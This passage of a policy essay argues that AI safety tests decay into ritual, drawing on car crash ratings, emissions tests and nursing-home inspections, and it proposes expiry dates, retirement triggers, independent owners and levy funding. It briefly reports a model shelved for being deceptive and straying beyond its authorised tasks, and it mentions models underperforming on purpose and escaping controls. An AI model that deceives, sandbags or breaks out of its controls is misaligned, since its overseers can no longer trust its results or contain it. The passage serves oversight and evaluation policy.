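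That would have been the start of saturation on an ordinary benchmark, but Euro NCAP keeps adding requirements, such as pedestrian protection and automatic braking, and raising the score needed for each star. It publishes its plans years ahead and now revises the rating every three years. Manufacturers know when the test will change and roughly how, so they can design for it, but they can't rely on an old result for long. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005. Fiat was still selling it in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars, largely because it lacked newer safety equipment.

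A five-star Euro NCAP rating from 2005 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2017. Euro NCAP gives up direct comparison across years to keep the top rating hard to get, which works because buyers mostly compare cars on sale at the same time.

A fixed timetable suits cars because a new model takes years to develop and the physics of a collision doesn't change. Four tests of dangerous AI capabilities stayed useful for an estimated 8.5 months on average, so a three-year cycle would leave developers without a working test most of the time. A star rating would also put less commercial pressure on AI developers, because people who choose a five-star car protect themselves and their passengers, whereas the victims of a dangerous AI model may never have used it. Euro NCAP can obtain an ordinary production car and crash it, but AI testers usually need the developer's help, particularly when testing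 a model without its safeguards.

### The signs in AI companies

The clearest sign of ritual in AI safety testing is that developers choose their own tests and thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, use different thresholds on the same virology test. Developers also decide when to retire a test, and although they often know the most about its faults, they have a stake in the decision. Outside testers such as SecureBio and AISI reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they depend on companies for access.

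Many test failures also have no fixed consequence. When Claude Opus 4.6 crossed most of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research skill, the company fell back on a staff survey. Moving from strict thresholds towards overall judgement may well make assessments more accurate, since a single threshold can be wrong, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would have stopped a release.

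There is less evidence of companies presenting saturated tests as proof of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that some tests are saturated. A developer can reasonably keep reporting a saturated test, for example to show that a new version has not become worse, as long as its case for release doesn't depend on that test.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of safety test results changing a company's plans. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the company had dropped a release planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving a leading model is expensive, so OpenAI evidently took the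 results seriously.

The case doesn't show whether the next bad result will have the same effect. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and could have decided otherwise. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the news. The company may have fixed the problem by then, which is what a good test should lead to, but outsiders would need results from the same tests on both models to check.

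### What the law and the pledges require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks are still far from standardised, so developers have to interpret much of this duty for themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The first two drafts of the code gave benchmarks as an example of the best available evaluations.

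Developers who sign the final code commit to more than benchmark scores. They agree to set acceptable levels of risk in advance, and not to go ahead if a model exceeds them. They should try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. They should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

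Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers generally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and they review their whole safety framework every year. The code doesn't require any specific test or set a date for retiring one. Its phrase "state of the art" discourages outdated tests to some extent, since a developer could hardly defend a test that everyone knows is saturated, but somebody still has to notice the problem and object.

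A developer can claim the exception for models that are at least as safe as an earlier one partly by citing benchmark scores. But two models that both score near the maximum look alike even if one is much more capable, so a developer could skip outside evaluation because of a saturated test just when that evaluation is most needed. The code calls for up-to-date benchmarks here too, so the risk depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets the rule.

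Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act's rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, and if it sets that level high enough, the Commission could have nothing to enforce.

In the United States, leading companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), they promised internal risk reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and boards that would independently review the auditors' reports. The Accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta,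 Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Step each company has agreed to take | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal rules for the controls into force | January 2027 |
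| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord | January 2027 |

A company could meet all five deadlines without anyone testing a model. It has to hire, announce, write standards and try to hold a meeting, all of which are means in Braithwaite's sense. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But the controls have a concrete aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should ensure models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could test that directly by giving a model a chance to break out and seeing whether the controls catch it.

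The announced deadlines also do not specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but Power's work on accounting raises the same question. A company that hires, pays and can dismiss its auditor may end up with a docile one.

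It is too early to call the Accord a ritual, because none of its deadlines has passed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start, and a company does need a team and an auditor before it can have an audit. Outsiders can also check such promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric and used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. This method is practical, but it could reward good paperwork, like the excellent records the nursing homes kept.

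### Fixed standards or adjustable ones

Supporters of fixed standards argue that companies can plan for them and courts can enforce them. A fixed threshold is also harder to relax quietly when a valuable product fails. But a fixed test becomes outdated, and a company with years to study it can tune its product to pass, as Volkswagen did.

Adjustable standards let testers keep up with new models, but every adjustment gives companies an opportunity to lobby. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added a road test for new cars. From 2017 it let new models of diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80, and it later reduced the factor to about 1.5. Part of the allowance covered the inaccuracy of portable measuring equipment. The rest gave manufacturers time to adapt, and critics saw it as a gift to the industry. Even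 so, the road test closed a loophole that the stricter laboratory limit had left open.

Outsiders often can't tell an honest correction from a concession. When Anthropic lowered the warning threshold in its virus-reconstruction trial, the experts it had consulted may have been right about how plans fail in a real laboratory. But the change also made a warning less likely, and Anthropic made the decision while standing to benefit from it.

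Detailed rules don't necessarily make inspections more consistent. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes, while Australia later had 31 broad ones. American inspectors couldn't check all of their standards, so each relied on a few favourites, and inspectors often disagreed about the same home. In Australia, agreement between inspectors on total compliance scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Braithwaite concludes that extra rules increase inspectors' discretion, because inspectors can choose which rules to apply. This evidence counts against the assumption that a longer list of required AI tests would make the results more reliable. It doesn't prove that broad standards are better, because the two countries' inspectors also differed in other ways, and two inspectors can agree and both be wrong.

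The two approaches can be combined. Euro NCAP sets in advance when its rating will change, but not every detail of the change. For AI, a law could specify which outcome to prevent, who decides and what happens after a failure, and leave the questions and attacks to the testers. When testers replace a test, they can link the old and new scales to find the score equivalent to the old threshold, so that the threshold isn't lowered unnoticed.

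### Expiry dates and retirement triggers

If a test has an expiry date, somebody has to justify using it after that date. To choose the date, suppose tests fail at a constant rate and last L months on average. The share still working after t months is then e^(−t/L). The table uses the two estimates of average lifespan for dangerous-capability tests, 8.5 months and a more optimistic 15 months.

| Months until expiry | Share of tests still working, average life 8.5 months (per cent) | Share of tests still working, average life 15 months (per cent) |
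|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 82 |
| 6 | 49 | 67 |
| 12 | 24 | 45 |
| 36 | 1 | 9 |

Both averages are rough, but a yearly review looks too slow under either one. Even with a six-month expiry date, a third to a half of the tests would have stopped working before they expired. A shorter period would mean replacing many tests that still work, and biology tests in particular are expensive to build.

A test can be retired based on results instead of a date. For example, a developer could commit in advance to stop citing a test to rule out a risk once any model crosses the test's threshold. The developer also needs an earlier trigger for starting work on a replacement. If the best score rises by r points a month and a new test takes b months to build, work should begin when the score is r × b points below the threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, a rise of 4 points a month and six months of building,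 work should start at 56 per cent. Scores sometimes jump, as they did when reasoning models arrived, so a cautious developer would start sooner.

Safeguard evaluations need different triggers, because the goal is a model that refuses everything harmful. Testers should respond to a near-perfect score with stronger attacks. Similarly, Australian nursing-home law requires even a home that meets a high standard to show that it has improved since the year before. Homes face no criminal penalty for failing to improve, and Braithwaite warns that improvement can itself become a ritual. In AI testing, for instance, a developer could report progress against ever more attacks of a kind it had already defeated.

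What happens after a test expires matters more than the expiry date. If a developer can drop a retired test, it has a reason to retire the tests its models are about to fail. When a test used to rule out a dangerous ability expires, the developer should have to treat the model as having that ability until a new test rules it out. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4. The rule would also give companies a commercial reason to pay for new tests early, since extra safeguards are costly. It would sometimes require those safeguards for harmless models, and a small developer could suffer because a larger one had used a test until it was no longer valid.

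### Who owns the test, and who pays for it

Independent owners have less reason to keep an easy test or drop an awkward one. Governments have begun to take on this role. According to Defense One (2026), a US directive in June gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking AI systems and determining which ones count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from seeing whether the tests still work. Constantin pointed out in July that the deadline was approaching just as public hacking tests were becoming saturated. An agency could publish how many models pass each test and when it last replaced a test, without revealing any questions.

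Auditors can also check the testers, as researchers did in nursing homes when they marked the knots instead of relying on the records. An AI auditor could slip a deliberately unsafe version of a model into a developer's test programme, without warning the staff, to see whether they flag it. If they miss it, their earlier passes are weak evidence of safety.

Braithwaite recommends putting independent audit reports on a public website, where rival auditors have a commercial reason to point out poor work. Some details of biology and hacking tests would have to stay private, but the auditor's methods, access and conclusions usually wouldn't.

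Outside pressure can undo an established ritual. In the late 1980s, American nursing homes regularly tied up 42 per cent of their residents, and inspectors accepted a doctor's signature as sufficient reason. After a national campaign drew attention to homes that managed without restraints, inspectors stopped accepting the signature alone and began asking whether staff had looked for an alternative. By 2006 the share of residents restrained had fallen below 4 per cent, though other changes in care may have contributed.

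A test also needs someone to maintain it after launch. In July 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, the catalogue of results that researchers had used to study how benchmark use concentrates and how benchmarks age. Copies of the data survived and the platform Hugging Face started a partial successor, but the research community lost its most complete running record of benchmark scores. Meta could easily have afforded to keep the site going, so the closure is evidence about ownership more than cost, because a shared resource had come to depend on one company's priorities.

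Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after it had covered more than 13,000 models. The team had already replaced the tests once, in 2024, when scores bunched near the top. In 2025 it said the leaderboard was becoming obsolete and could encourage developers to improve in directions that no longer mattered. Safety evaluations need this kind of deliberate retirement, although in this case nobody had set the conditions for it in advance.

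Safety evaluations need steadier funding than either of these had, because a dangerous model could be released during a gap in testing. One option is a levy on large developers, paid to a body that chooses the tests and auditors. Companies would still bear the cost, but none could save money by letting a test become outdated or by hiring a more lenient auditor. The levy would have to cover several years of new questions, expert reviewers and reruns of old models, because a grant that pays only for a test's launch leaves nobody responsible for replacing it.
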